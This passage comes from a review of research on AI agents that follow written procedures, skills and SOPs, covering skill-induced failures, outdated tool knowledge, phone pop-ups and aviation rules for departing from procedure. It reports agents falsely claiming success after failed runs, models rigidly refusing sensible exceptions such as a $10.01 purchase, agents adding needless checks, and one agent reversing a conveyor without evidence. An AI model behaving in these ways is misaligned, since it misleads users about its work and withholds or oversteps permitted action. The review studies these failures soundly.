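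These skills therefore worked more like reminders than instructions, partly because the researchers chose tasks that the agent had already completed at least once without help. Skills can also supply missing facts. *HexaShell* (2026) describes robot tasks in which the agent could handle the objects but did not know exactly what counted as success, such as which end of each pen should point up in a pen holder. A few lines in the skill were enough to supply this information.

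The judge labelled 10.0% of the skill runs, roughly a quarter of those that failed, as cases where the agent misapplied or ignored the guidance. It gave the same label to 0.8% of the runs with no aid. Those labels must be wrong because the agents had no skill to misapply, but errors at that rate could not account for the 10.0%. Other failures became rarer with skills. For example, software setup problems fell from 5.3% of runs to 0.2%, and output in the wrong format fell from 7.4% to 3.2%. The overall success rate changed little, partly because the skills prevented some failures and caused others.

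### Runs that differ only in the skill

*Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites SkillsBench's finding that skills raised the average success rate but lowered it on 16 of 84 tasks. Some of those 16 drops may be due to chance, and the success rates don't show what went wrong in the others.

Dong and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the SkillsBench tasks and on tasks from a collection of 490 software jobs, changing only the skill between runs. They used the skills that came with the tasks and public skills with closely matching descriptions from two skill-sharing websites. They counted a failure when the agent failed with one skill but passed with another or with none. They counted an increase in resource use when the agent passed both times but used more text and more time with one skill, and at least one of the two more than doubled.

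The researchers confirmed 125 failures and 182 cost increases. These counts don't give a failure rate, because the researchers were looking for harm and discarded ambiguous cases and duplicates. In 87 of the failures, the successful run had used a different skill, so the agent might also have failed with no skill. Only in the other 38 did the agent fail with a skill after passing without one, and a few of those could be bad luck, since an agent's results vary between runs.

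*Learning by Doing* (2026) gives a better idea of the balance between benefit and harm, and it tested newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. On one set of business tasks, the researchers counted a task as won if the agent passed at least two of three attempts with skills and at most one without. In each of nine settings, there were between 73 and 94 wins and between 14 and 32 losses, so skills did more good than harm, but losses were not rare. In every setting, a few of the losses were on tasks where the agent had read a skill made for that task.

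### Four ways a procedure causes failure

The failures that Dong and colleagues collected fit roughly into four mechanisms. The table's grouping is looser than their own categories, and some cases could go in more than one row.

| Mechanism | Failures | What happened in one case or group of cases |
|---|---|---|
| The agent loads the wrong procedure | 2 | A skill for building applications led the agent to leave out files that a library-maintenance task required |
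| The procedure is the right one but rests on a false assumption | 37 | The agent tested its work on a different copy of the software from the one the examiners used |
| The agent applies a correct step mechanically | 82 | The agent copied the settings in the skill's example and left out one that the task required |
| The procedure adds needless steps | 4 | The agent spent its budget on set-up and checks before finishing the work |

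Almost all the failures involved skills that looked relevant, partly because the researchers kept only skills with matching descriptions and let the agent decline to load one. But it also makes sense that a relevant skill would be more dangerous than an irrelevant one. An agent repairing a spreadsheet may adopt every default in a skill for repairing spreadsheets, but it has little reason to use a skill for editing photographs.

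Loading the wrong skill may do little harm if the agent also loads the right one. Jiang and colleagues gave agents libraries of between five and 100 skills, each including the ones that matched the task. As the library grew, the share of agents' used skills that matched the task fell from 29.6% to 3.3%. The agents' success rate barely changed, at 36.4% with the smallest library and 39.3% with the largest. Even with 100 skills, the agents usually found most of the matching ones along with many others. By contrast, the trainee doctors who picked the wrong treatment card had only that card to follow.

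False assumptions are harder to notice because the rest of the procedure fits. In one of Dong and colleagues' cases, the task was to add a feature to a project's copy of openpyxl, a spreadsheet library. The copy was too old to work with the installed version of the programming language. The agent with the skill installed a newer openpyxl elsewhere, moved out of the project folder and tested its work there. The examiners' test used the project's copy, so the agent's work failed. In the comparison run, the agent changed an outdated line in the project, checked its work there and passed.

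The largest group of failures came from agents treating an example as the full set of requirements. One task was to write a program that finds relevant documents and uses them to answer questions. Users had to be able to adjust both the document search and the language model's settings. The skill's example had options only for the search, and the agent built those but left out the model settings. The skill contained nothing false, but the agent seems to have relied on the example instead of going back to the request.

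Good advice can also fail when an agent follows it in every situation. In *HexaShell*, the skill for making toast included advice against passing slices of bread between a two-armed robot's arms. In three cluttered layouts, the agent with the skill carried each slice with one arm, lost a slice and failed. The agent without the skill passed the slices between its arms and succeeded. This is the first of Dekker's two failures, keeping to a procedure that doesn't fit the situation.

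### How optional checks become mandatory

The skill led the agent to take needless steps, which caused few outright failures but accounted for 114 of the 182 cost increases. In 67 of these 114 cases, the agent repeated tests, rebuilt software or went through a checklist after it had produced the main result. In another 30, it used a more elaborate method than the task needed. The length of the skill was the main cause less often, in 43 cases.

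A skill's author writes for many tasks and tends to include every check that might be useful. Dong and colleagues give a simplified skill that ends with an instruction to run the full test suite and fix all failures before stopping. That is sensible after a major change to a program, but after a one-line change it could lead the agent to repair faults unrelated to the task. An experienced programmer would recognize the instruction as general advice, but it is worded exactly like the essential steps, so an agent can easily treat it as a binding rule.

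It would be a mistake to cut checks that protect against something serious. A surgical team counts sponges after every operation even though the count is nearly always right. Dong and colleagues measured only whether the agent passed and what it cost, so a check that could prevent a rare disaster in real use would look wasteful in their data.

### When a tool changes after the agent has learned to use it

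A procedure can also start out correct and become wrong later. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, collected 107 real changes to software packages and services that broke an assumption in one of 22 skills. They tested ways of detecting and repairing outdated skills, but not how agents behave when they use one.

Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, tested this with a small calendar, a task list and a mail service, each built in versions that differed in one detail. For example, the field for a meeting's participants was "attendees" in one version of the calendar and "guests" in the other. After an agent had successfully completed a task on one version, the researchers switched versions without telling it and gave it a similar task. If the agent used the old field name, the calendar accepted the request but saved the meeting with no participants.

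In one run, the calendar tool's definition in the agent's context listed a "guests" parameter. The agent wrote "attendees" anyway, as it had in an earlier task, and told the user that it had scheduled the meeting. Without the earlier task, the same model used "guests" and succeeded.

The researchers also compared several ways of keeping what the agent had learned. In these tests, the second task depended on information from the first, such as who was on the user's review panel.

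| Where the agent kept its experience | Success if the tool stayed the same | Success if the tool changed |
|---|---|---|
| In the conversation | 100% | 47% |
| In a file of notes | 99% | 72% |
| In notes retrieved by a search | 96% | 76% |
| In a skill | 91% | 61% |

The skill in this test was a short program that the agent had written for itself, together with a note, so it differs from an SOP that an expert writes for an agent. After the change, it was still much better than nothing, because agents with no experience almost never had the information they needed. But when full documentation let agents do the task without experience, outdated experience was worse than none. Agents with no experience then succeeded on 88% to 100% of tasks, depending on the type of change, and experienced agents on 26% to 49%.

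Experienced agents failed mainly because they stopped looking things up. They searched the documentation before acting in at most 6% of runs, and did so no more often when their experience was out of date. One agent noticed that the tool's current definition no longer listed the meeting's duration in minutes but included it anyway, writing "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." In 347 of the 348 runs that failed with full documentation, agents reported success, so the user would have had no warning.

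Xu and colleagues made their services accept outdated requests without an error, which some real services do but many don't. El Hattami, Chapados and Pal (2026), in *SKILL.nb*, used real versions of GitLab, a website for managing software projects. On newer versions, existing systems that reuse stored workflows scored 10.6 to 14.4 points lower with their old workflows than when they started afresh. These losses are smaller than most in the table, perhaps because many tasks didn't involve anything that had changed.

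Updating an agent's information may not be enough if it has already made a plan. In 25 of 30 runs of an exploratory test in *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026), the agent had a revised requirement but also a plan based on the original one. It followed the plan and took the wrong action in 15 of these runs, and took the right action in the other 10. The researchers chose this measure after seeing the runs, so the exact split matters less than the fact that both outcomes were common.

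Agents can also handle an outdated procedure without trouble. Cao (2026), in *Procedural Memory Under Change*, gave a small language model a shopping procedure that said to find the cheapest item in each category and add up the prices. In one test, a $5 discount made another pair of items cheaper than the pair the procedure would select. The model chose the discounted pair whether or not it had the procedure, and Cao found none of the predicted errors in 32 runs. But the prompt contained all the prices and the discount, the tasks were short, and Cao tested only one model, once per case. An agent that has to look for the relevant fact is probably more likely to rely on the old procedure.

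### Situations the procedure leaves out

Even an up-to-date SOP leaves out much of what an experienced worker knows. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (2026) gives the example of a rule that expenses above $250 need a manager's approval. Such a rule typically doesn't explain how to find the manager's ID or which system to use for the request. An agent has to search for, ask about or guess these details, which an experienced clerk already knows.

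In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, Xia (2026) tested how agents handle such gaps on a laboratory production line. The agents worked through a digital twin, a software model that tracks the state of the physical equipment. They read a series of events, such as a part arriving at a holder, and chose the next command. The routine cases followed the line's SOPs, while the exceptions included missing parts, failed sensors and unusual requests.

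| Model | Correct commands in routine cases | Correct commands in exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 41% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87% | 50% |
| Qwen2 7B | 63% | 69% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 34% | 19% |

In one exception, a conveyor would not move forward. The correct command was to alert the supervisor, but the agent ran the conveyor in reverse to clear a possible jam. This is closer to Dekker's second failure, adapting without knowing enough about the situation. The agent's guess was reasonable, and human raters gave its explanation three out of five. But the agent had no evidence of a jam, and reversing a broken conveyor might have damaged it.

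These models date from about 2024, so the scores may not apply to current ones. Judging from the percentages, there were also only about 32 exceptions, and an agent got no credit for a sensible command that differed from the expected one. Even so, GPT-4o's perfect performance on the SOP cases was a poor guide to how it would handle the rest. A developer who tests an agent only on situations that the SOP covers would miss this.

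Fine-tuning on examples of events and correct commands raised GPT-4o's score on the exceptions to 100%. But if the training examples included similar exceptions, the ones in the test were no longer unanticipated. The airline pilots in the simulator experiment likewise did well when emergencies came in the form they had practised. Fine-tuning on known exceptions is worth doing, but a high score afterwards doesn't show how the agent would respond to a new kind of event.

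### Whether stronger models follow bad procedures less

The evidence is mixed on whether a stronger model will recognize a bad instruction and ignore it, and none of these studies varied only the model's strength.

*Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) gave five models faulty computer code to repair, along with a diagnosis of the fault that was sometimes wrong. GPT-5.3 Codex resisted the wrong diagnoses best and GLM-5 was harmed most by them, which offers some support for the idea that stronger models over-follow less. However, all five models did worse with a wrong diagnosis than when they worked out the fault themselves. When the researchers asked the same models whether each wrong diagnosis was correct, they overwhelmingly recognized that it was not. A model that can recognize a bad instruction when asked may therefore still follow it while working.

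Other results give less support to the idea. On Xia's production line, the small Qwen2 model handled more exceptions correctly than GPT-4o did, but this tested how models fill gaps, not whether they follow bad steps. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, also found that weaker models sometimes beat stronger ones in a game whose conditions changed partway through, but their agents had no written procedure. Training may even make the problem worse. According to *Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (2026), training a model and its skills together makes agents more fragile to later changes in those skills.

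Xu and colleagues' results suggest that whether a model checks its work can matter more than whether it follows the old procedure. After a change that was visible in the tool's definition or described in the documentation, Qwen3.8-Flash succeeded every time and MiniMax-M3 only 5% of the time, though they used the old procedure in 88% and 95% of runs, respectively. Qwen checked the saved result after every change it made and corrected its mistakes, while MiniMax never checked.

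The same was true of all six models in that test. Agents that used the old procedure and then looked at the result recovered in 94 of 97 runs, while those that didn't look failed in 183 of 184. Telling agents to check the saved result raised their success rate from 46% to 91%, but they then needed more than twice as many steps as agents whose experience was still valid. If the calendar had not changed, Dong and colleagues would probably count many of those steps as waste, but an agent usually can't tell in advance whether it has changed.

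## When the phone shows a screen the steps do not mention

Phone apps often don't match the written steps. An app may open with an advertisement, ask the user to log in again or move a menu in an update, and the item the user wants may be out of stock. Pilots seldom meet an emergency that no checklist covers, but in a single task a phone agent could meet several screens that its SOP leaves out.

Researchers have rarely tested how phone agents following written steps handle pop-ups and other disturbances. Tests of written steps have mostly used interfaces that matched the steps, and the phone agents tested with disturbances usually had a goal but no steps.

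### Agents that follow written steps

In *PGGA*, Hsiung, Chen and colleagues at Amazon gave models written plans for 57 tasks in an iPhone's settings, such as changing the language to Spanish. They fine-tuned a small model, ShowUI-2B, to follow plans and called the result the Plan-Grounded GUI Agent. (A GUI, or graphical user interface, is a screen of buttons and menus.) They compared it with the original ShowUI-2B and with GTA1-7B, a larger model built for operating screens. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed.

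| Model | No plan | Plan from a web search | Plan from the correct path |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShowUI-2B | 1.8% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Plan-Grounded GUI Agent | 7.0% | 19.3% | 54.4% |
| GTA1-7B | 0% | 29.8% | 45.6% |

The plans in the last column were bound to match the phone, because a language model wrote them from the recorded correct actions. MobileAgent's SOPs had the same advantage. The models also seem to have worked on recorded screens, since every step score fits the same 241 steps. If so, a wrong tap would not have led to a new screen. The gains show that two of the models could use correct steps, but they don't show whether those models could cope when a step was wrong.

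The closest test of wrong steps used plans that GPT-5.4 wrote from web search results. Some had faults, such as a missing prerequisite or steps in the wrong order. The Plan-Grounded GUI Agent completed 31 tasks with the correct plans but 11 with these, while GTA1-7B went from 26 to 17. Hsiung and colleagues describe their agent as "more literal and less recovery-oriented". Training a model to follow plans may therefore also make it follow bad ones, although the two models differ in size as well as training. The researchers did not deliberately use outdated plans, and they left detecting plans that contradict the screen to future work.

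*Mobile-Agent-RAG* (Zhou, Li and colleagues) retrieves written guidance at two levels. At the start of a task, a planning agent receives the steps that people took in similar tasks. For each action, a second agent retrieves an example from the same app, consisting of a subtask, a screenshot and the action to take. This resembles giving an agent one step at a time, except that the example comes from an earlier task. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the system completed 76% of tasks that involved several apps, compared with 48% for Mobile-Agent-E, the system it extends, and 56% for a version of Mobile-Agent-E that learns from its own runs.

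The percentages are consistent with a test of 25 tasks, so the lead over the better rival would be about five tasks. The stored steps came from the same collection of tasks as the test, and people checked the second agent's examples and corrected or discarded bad ones, so the guidance probably matched the apps well. Zhou and colleagues do not report a test with wrong or outdated steps.

*GUIOpsBench* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on cloud consoles, the web pages where engineers set up servers and networks. Many of its standard operating procedures (SOPs) came from the latest official documentation of four cloud providers. A language model rewrote each of these to list the prerequisites, the steps, the screen to expect after each step, and a final check. The other SOPs came from recordings of software exploring the consoles.

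Even with an SOP that should have matched the console, the best model completed only 13.7% of tasks from screenshots alone. The best result rose to 50.1% when four agents shared the work and could also use the page's underlying structure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 2.4% to 48.9%. Much of the difficulty was probably in clicking small buttons on crowded pages, which an SOP can't help with much. Huang and colleagues left out the strongest models because they were slow and expensive. They always supplied the SOP and never tried an outdated one, so the benchmark does not measure how much the SOPs helped or how the agents would have handled a wrong step. Pop-ups sometimes appeared on the live consoles, but only by chance.

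### Pop-ups, advertisements and moved buttons

*SMAN-Bench* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on recordings from 20 apps full of advertisements. Each of the 100 tasks included at least five disturbances, such as a login page, a permission request or an offer of a paid subscription. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got every action right in 15.5% of these tasks, compared with 39% of the more complex tasks in ordinary apps.

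Part of this drop is due to length, since the tasks with disturbances averaged 12.7 steps and the others 8.2. If every step were equally likely to go right, the extra steps alone would lower the success rate to about 23%:

0.39^(12.7/8.2) ≈ 0.23

By this rough estimate, length accounts for about two-thirds of the drop. The disturbances and other differences between the apps account for the rest.

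The same researchers inserted one advertisement into each of 2,504 existing recordings, which keeps the tasks almost the same length. OS-Atlas-7B, a model trained to operate screens, responded correctly to the advertisement only 21.7% of the time. Its accuracy over all steps fell by only 3.5 points, to 45.1%, because most steps had no advertisement and mistakes don't carry over between recorded screens. On a live phone, some advertisements disappear after a countdown, so a tap on the close button can land on whatever was underneath. MobileAgent's SOPs would have helped little with these advertisements because they left out "back" and "close" actions.

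*Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on running simulated phones, so their mistakes had consequences. People completed 94.1% of the 236 tasks both with and without unexpected windows, alerts and jumps to other apps. With these interruptions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 74.2% to 64.8% and Gemini 3 Pro from 72.9% to 61.9%. The agents' scores allow three attempts at each task, so they would probably be lower with only one.

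Liu, Da and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidReality*, added 24 kinds of disturbance to the AndroidWorld tasks and reported that eight agents lost between 13 and 36 points. The largest loss is doubtful because, for two agents, the researchers compared their own disturbed runs with the developers' published scores without disturbances. One of the two, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, had a published score of 64.2%, but Gan and colleagues measured it at 29.7% without disturbances on a larger set of similar tasks. Much of its apparent loss may therefore come from differences between how the developers and the researchers ran their tests. The other six agents still lost a lot, between 13 and 25 points.

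Changes in the display, such as larger text or a rotated screen, caused the most consistent losses. An instruction to tap "Display" is still correct after the text gets larger, but the agents often tapped where the button used to be, in extreme cases dozens of times. In other runs, a tap did nothing and the agent carried on as though it had worked. Some agents treated a pop-up as part of the task and filled in its forms or followed its links. Others closed the pop-up correctly but then restarted the task or declared it finished. An SOP might help with this last problem by keeping the remaining steps in the context, but these agents didn't have one.

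Closing a pop-up can be the wrong response. In one test in *D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a map app asks for permission to use the phone's location. If the agent refuses, the app closes and the agent can't get directions. If it accepts, it lands on a settings page it did not expect, where it has to turn the permission on and then find its way back. With this and other interruptions, the success rates of two leading agents fell by up to 33%.

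Training an agent on disturbances helps it handle some of them. Gan and colleagues trained GUI-Owl-7B, another model built for phones, by trial and error. Its success rate with unexpected windows was 43.2% before training, 45.3% after training on undisturbed tasks and 54.2% after training with such windows. When the disturbance trapped the agent in a loop of repeated screens, similar training raised its success rate only from 35.6% to 36.4%. The agent has to notice a loop from its history, since each screen may look normal.

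### Comparing each screen with a prediction

An agent can notice a deviation more reliably if it has already predicted what the next screen should show. *Agent-SAMA* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats each app as a finite state machine, a map of screens and the actions that lead from one to another. The system builds this map as it works, and for each screen a model writes a description, a prediction of the next screen, and conditions that should hold before and after the move.

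After each action, another agent compares the new screen with the prediction and judges whether the action succeeded, changed nothing or failed. If the action did not succeed, the system tries to go back to an earlier screen it has verified, then retries the subtask. If it repeatedly fails to get back, it makes a new plan. In a shopping app, for example, tapping a product should open that product's page. If the tap opens an advertiser's website instead, the system can go back to the search results before doing anything else.

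On 25 tasks, most of which involved several apps, Agent-SAMA completed 21, while the version of Mobile-Agent-E that learns from its own runs completed 18. Agent-SAMA made 32 errors and recovered from 72% of them, while Mobile-Agent-E made 49 and recovered from 67%. Agent-SAMA's advantage therefore came more from avoiding errors than from recovering better. Removing its before-and-after conditions reduced the number of tasks completed on both sets tested, though only slightly, from 21 to 18 on these 25 tasks and from 16 to 14 on a second set of 20.

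Guo and colleagues did not add disturbances on purpose, and they say future tests should cover third-party advertisements. The system's own model also writes the predictions, so its mistakes about the app can make them wrong. An SOP that describes the expected screens, as in GUIOpsBench, would give the agent a separate source to check against, although an app update could make those descriptions wrong too.

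Liu and colleagues tested a simpler check, with and without disturbances. Before each action, the agent's own model answers four questions: whether it is stuck, whether the last action worked, whether something is interrupting the task, and whether the screen still belongs to the task. If it finds a problem, it takes a few corrective actions before continuing. The check reduced the number of tasks GUI-Owl-7B failed from 60 to 50 with disturbances and from 44 to 35 without them. Disturbances still caused about as many additional failures as they had without the check.

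### An illustration with five steps

Suppose a user wants Night Light, which makes the screen's colours warmer, to run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. The SOP has five steps: open Settings, tap "Display", tap "Night Light", tap "Schedule" and set the hours. On this phone, a dialog appears at step 2 for sharing the user's location so that the phone can adjust the screen automatically. An update has also renamed the "Schedule" menu at step 4 to "Turn on automatically".

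The table is an invented illustration of how three kinds of agent might respond.

| Step | Literal follower | Agent that ignores the SOP | Agent that checks each expected screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open Settings | Opens it | Opens it | Opens it and finds "Display" in the list |
| 2. Tap "Display"; the location dialog appears | Goes on to step 3 without dealing with the dialog | Taps "Don't allow" | Notices that this is not the Display page, taps "Don't allow" because fixed hours don't need a location, and checks that the page is now open |
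| 3. Tap "Night Light" | Taps where the menu should be, hits "Allow" instead, then tries again and opens the menu | Opens "Bedtime mode", which also has a schedule | Opens the menu and looks for "Schedule" |
| 4. Tap "Schedule", now "Turn on automatically" | Scrolls up and down looking for "Schedule" until it runs out of steps | Opens the Bedtime schedule | Tries "Turn on automatically" and finds the start and end times it expected |
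| 5. Set the hours | Never gets this far | Sets 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and reports success | Sets the hours and reads them back from the screen |
| Result | The phone shares the user's location, and Night Light has no schedule | The phone silences calls at night, and Night Light has no schedule | Night Light has the right schedule |

The agent that ignores the SOP could well succeed on a phone whose menus it knows, and the new name would not delay it. The checking agent could also fail, for example if it tried "Bedtime mode" first and accepted it because that setting also had start and end times. It needs to check both that the hours are correct and that they belong to Night Light.

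The location dialog would matter much more if the user had asked for Night Light from sunset to sunrise, because the phone might need a location to work out the times. Refusing could then keep the agent from finishing the task, while accepting would share information the user had not agreed to share, so the agent should stop and ask the user.

### Deviations that need the user's approval

An agent can usually work around an unexpected screen if it changes only the route through the app. The agent should ask first if the screen changes what the user gets, what it costs or who receives the user's personal data. The same kind of screen can belong in either group, as these examples show.

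| What happens | Usually safe | Ask the user first |
|---|---|---|
| A pop-up covers the app | Close an advertisement or a request for a rating | Accept a free trial that later becomes a paid subscription |
| A menu has moved | Find the same setting under its new name | Use another setting that does more than the user asked |
| The app asks for a login | Continue without an account if the task does not need one | Create an account or enter a phone number |
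| The app asks for a permission | Refuse it if the task does not need it | Grant access to the user's location or contacts |
| An item is out of stock | Look for the same item at the same price from the same seller | Buy a substitute or pay more |
| The hospital's appointment page has changed | Reach the same appointment from another page | Accept a different doctor or a new booking fee |

Blanket instructions for unexpected screens can be wrong for some tasks. The appendix to *Mobile-Agent-RAG* (2025) lists tips given to both its agent and Mobile-Agent-E, including not to add payment information, to ignore sign-in requests or continue as a guest, and to close pop-ups when opening an app. The first tip protects the user from unexpected charges. The other two work well for finding a restaurant, but a guest booking at a hospital might not appear in the patient's record.

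An instruction to close interruptions could be worse in the hospital example, where the patient has to see a consent notice before paying. Liu and colleagues count consent sheets as disturbances and instruct the recovering agent to close or decline whatever is in the way. That is sensible for a request to share data with advertisers, but if the agent mistook the hospital's notice for the same kind of interruption, it would break the SOP's one binding rule.

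Benchmark scores might not reveal such mistakes. AndroidReality keeps AndroidWorld's original success checks, which test whether the agent completed the assigned task, so an agent could accept a trial offer, complete the task and still pass. Chen and colleagues likewise judge success from the final screen, and deliberately allow detours. This is fair to an agent that corrects a wrong tap, but an agent that shared the user's location unnecessarily can also receive full marks.

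Some benchmarks give the agent a way to hand over to a person. *GUI-Robust* (2025), which drew on 5,318 sessions of people using websites and desktop programs, includes one action for waiting and another for involving a person. In *MobileBench-OL* (2026), by contrast, login pages are among the pop-ups that the agent must close. Closing the page is right when the login is optional, but if the task requires an account, the agent needs to involve the user, who can log in or decide to stop.

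## Writing and testing a procedure that allows for exceptions

A developer can't foresee every screen an agent will encounter, so an SOP should also cover what the agent may do when a step doesn't fit the situation. Aviation regulators and airlines have dealt with the same problem for decades. They let crews depart from procedures under narrow conditions and hold one person responsible for the decision.

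### The captain's emergency authority

US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation. eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* allows that pilot to break any of the general flight rules in an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, but only as far as the emergency requires. The head of the FAA can then ask for a written report. Under the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015), a pilot who uses this authority to depart from an air traffic control clearance must also notify the controllers as soon as possible and get an amended clearance.

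A captain with a fire on board may therefore exceed the speed limit below 10,000 feet, but may not ignore rules that have nothing to do with the fire. Crews under stress may not think of this authority, so Burian recommends that emergency checklists remind them that they can and should break a rule if safety requires it.

The regulation covers federal rules, but each airline is responsible for its own procedures. Degani and Wiener (1994), in *On the Design of Flight-Deck Procedures*, drew on cockpit observations, accident reports and interviews with pilots and managers. They concluded that no airline can write a procedure for every situation, and that managers who normally try to minimize departures from procedure must accept them in an emergency. They also noticed that people tend to judge a departure by its result, so a pilot who breaks a procedure is a hero if the flight is saved but may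 be blamed for the departure if it isn't. They wanted airlines to settle their position on departures in advance, through written policies.

This authority assumes a captain who has learned what the rules protect against, has practised emergencies in a simulator, usually has a colleague who can object, and has a licence and a career to lose. A language model may have learned something about the purpose of a rule, but it can't answer for a decision afterwards, so the company that runs the agent has to. The closest equivalent of the captain's report is a log entry and a message to the user. Software, rather than the agent, should produce both, because an agent that has used an outdated procedure often reports success without checking.

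### Limits on a crew's discretion

Most departures from procedure happen on ordinary flights, where no emergency justifies them. *Designing Flightdeck Procedures* (Barshi, Mauro and colleagues, 2016) recommends fixed procedures only for tasks that have one acceptable method. For other tasks, the airline can let the crew choose within limits.

When landing, for example, crews can choose between flap settings and have some freedom over when to lower the landing gear. But if the aircraft is not ready by a set point on the approach, they must abandon the landing and go around. The airline sets this point high enough that a crew that reacts late still has time to climb away. The crew does not have to decide, while tired and close to the ground, whether the approach is still good enough. The crew of US Airways 1549 had no comparable point at which to stop trying to restart the engines.

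A crew also needs to know when a procedure applies. Barshi and colleagues advise naming an emergency checklist after what the crew can observe, such as "Smoke in the cockpit", rather than after the system that may be causing it. The Swissair 111 crew had to guess the source of the smoke before they could choose a checklist.

Within a procedure, each condition should come before the action it governs. Degani and Wiener reproduce a checklist for a faulty engine start that breaks this rule. The instruction to set the start selector to its ground position comes before a note that in some cases the crew must first wait for the engine to slow down. Some pilots wrote the restriction on the card themselves, which was against regulations. An agent that receives one step at a time could easily make the mistake these pilots feared, because it would act before it received the note.

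Barshi and colleagues advise designers to avoid memory items where possible. An agent has less need for memory items than a crew does, because the SOP stays in its context. But if the agent loads its SOPs as skills, any rule that must always apply belongs in the standing instructions, in case the agent doesn't load the right skill.

Barshi and colleagues report that in one carefully evaluated case, pilots' observed errors fell by 84% after an airline adopted procedures developed in this way. This single case is some evidence that such design work helps, but the new procedures probably differed from the old ones in many ways, so it doesn't show which recommendations mattered.

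### Purpose, and when to make an exception

Degani and Wiener list six things a procedure should specify: the task, when to do it, who does it, the actions, their order and the feedback that shows it worked. The hospital SOP covers the task, the actions and their order. It leaves out when the procedure applies and what the agent should see after each step, and it gives no reasons. Airlines can explain the reasons in a training manual, but an agent usually hasn't seen the manual, so its SOP has to include the reasons.

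Models have been bad at recognizing sensible exceptions to a rule, and giving them the reason for the rule might help. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, gave 303 people and 13 language models six situations in which somebody might break a rule. In one, a friend wants flour for a birthday cake and has set a limit of $10, but the flour costs $10.01. Most of the people (92.3%) would have bought it, while the models mostly refused. GPT-4o refused even when the researchers told it to reason about consequences, saying that the friend might feel their instructions had not been respected.

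Asking the models to reason step by step helped slightly. Fine-tuning them on people's explanations helped much more, and only 50 examples also made the OpenAI models behave more like people in situations they had not been trained on. *From Literal to Liberal* (2025) proposes a cheaper alternative, a prompt that tells the model to work out the user's goal, classify the rule and weigh the possible results before it decides. Step-by-step reasoning helped only slightly in the earlier study, so a developer should test such a prompt before relying on it.

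Agreement with most people is also a doubtful standard for a binding rule. In another of the six situations, 79.1% of people approved welfare benefits for a family that earned one dollar too much to qualify. Approving the benefits may be kind, but an official may have no power to do so. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be less rigid.

Models can also depart from a rule when they have no good reason to. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), an agent played poker using a rule based on its estimated chance of winning. The rule required a raise when that chance was above roughly 22%. In one hand the agent restated the rule correctly and estimated its chance at 42%, but then overrode the rule, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Adding an instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut such misapplications from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. Yuan and colleagues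 found something similar in the simulated cockpit, where some models justified departing from handbook steps.

The poker player could therefore do worse with a general instruction to be flexible, as could the flour buyer if told to be mechanical. Developers will probably do better to specify which steps the agent may change.

### Requirements, branches and expected results

A procedure can use the words MUST, SHOULD and MAY to show which steps allow exceptions. RFC 2119, a 1997 document that defines them for internet standards, uses MUST for an absolute requirement and MAY for something optional. SHOULD permits an exception if there is a good reason and whoever makes it has weighed the consequences. In the hospital SOP, the agent MUST show the consent notice before paying. Using the registration button on the front page is only a SHOULD, because another route to the same form would also work.

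These words did little by themselves when Schabert and Peters rewrote their SOPs. Appending information about the tools to the original SOPs also did little, raising DeepSeek's score by less than a point. The full rewrite helped far more, but the share of correct answers that the agent reached without following the procedure rose from 0.3% to 5.1%, apparently because it could now infer some answers without using the tools. A developer who makes an SOP clearer should therefore check that the agent still does the required steps.

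Thresholds need particular care. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* points out that an agent may not know whether a $250 approval limit includes an expense of exactly $250.

If the developer can foresee an exception, an explicit branch is safer than permission to improvise. *SOP-Agent* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2025) turns each standard operating procedure into a decision graph. Each point in the graph is an action, and each link to the next action is either unconditional or has an IF condition. At each step, software gives the model only the actions that can come next, along with their conditions. The model chooses one, and the software moves to that action in the graph.

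Ye and colleagues tested a GPT-4 agent with and without a standard operating procedure (SOP) on 134 household tasks in a text-based game. With examples in the prompt, the agent completed 88.8% of the tasks with an SOP and 84.3% without, a difference of six tasks that could be due to chance. On 200 questions that required searching Wikipedia, the share of exact answers rose only from 44.8% without an SOP to 46.4% with one. The system scored 99.8% on a customer service test that the researchers wrote themselves.

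The graph did not stop the model from relying on its own ideas. In tasks that involved examining an object under a desk lamp, the SOP had the agent pick up the object, but the agent tended to pick up the lamp instead. Limiting the agent to certain actions can't prevent this if picking things up is one of them. The limit can also block a sensible response to a situation the graph doesn't cover. Each point where the agent chooses should therefore include an option to stop and ask, although Ye and colleagues' results don't show whether that would work.

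An SOP should also describe the result to expect after a step. Barshi and colleagues distinguish verification, which confirms that the crew took an action, from validation, which confirms that the system is now in the right state. They prefer answers such as "position fifteen, indicated fifteen" to "set", because the pilot then has to read both the handle and the gauge. Similarly, a phone agent could report the appointment time shown on the confirmation page instead of saying that it booked the appointment.

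### Stopping before it is too late

An instruction to stop and ask works only if the agent recognizes when to do so. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. One task in each pair was fine to carry out. The other was the same except for one change that made it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two conflicting records. The agent got credit for a pair only if it completed the first task and refused or asked a question in the second, so an agent that always acted or always refused would score zero.

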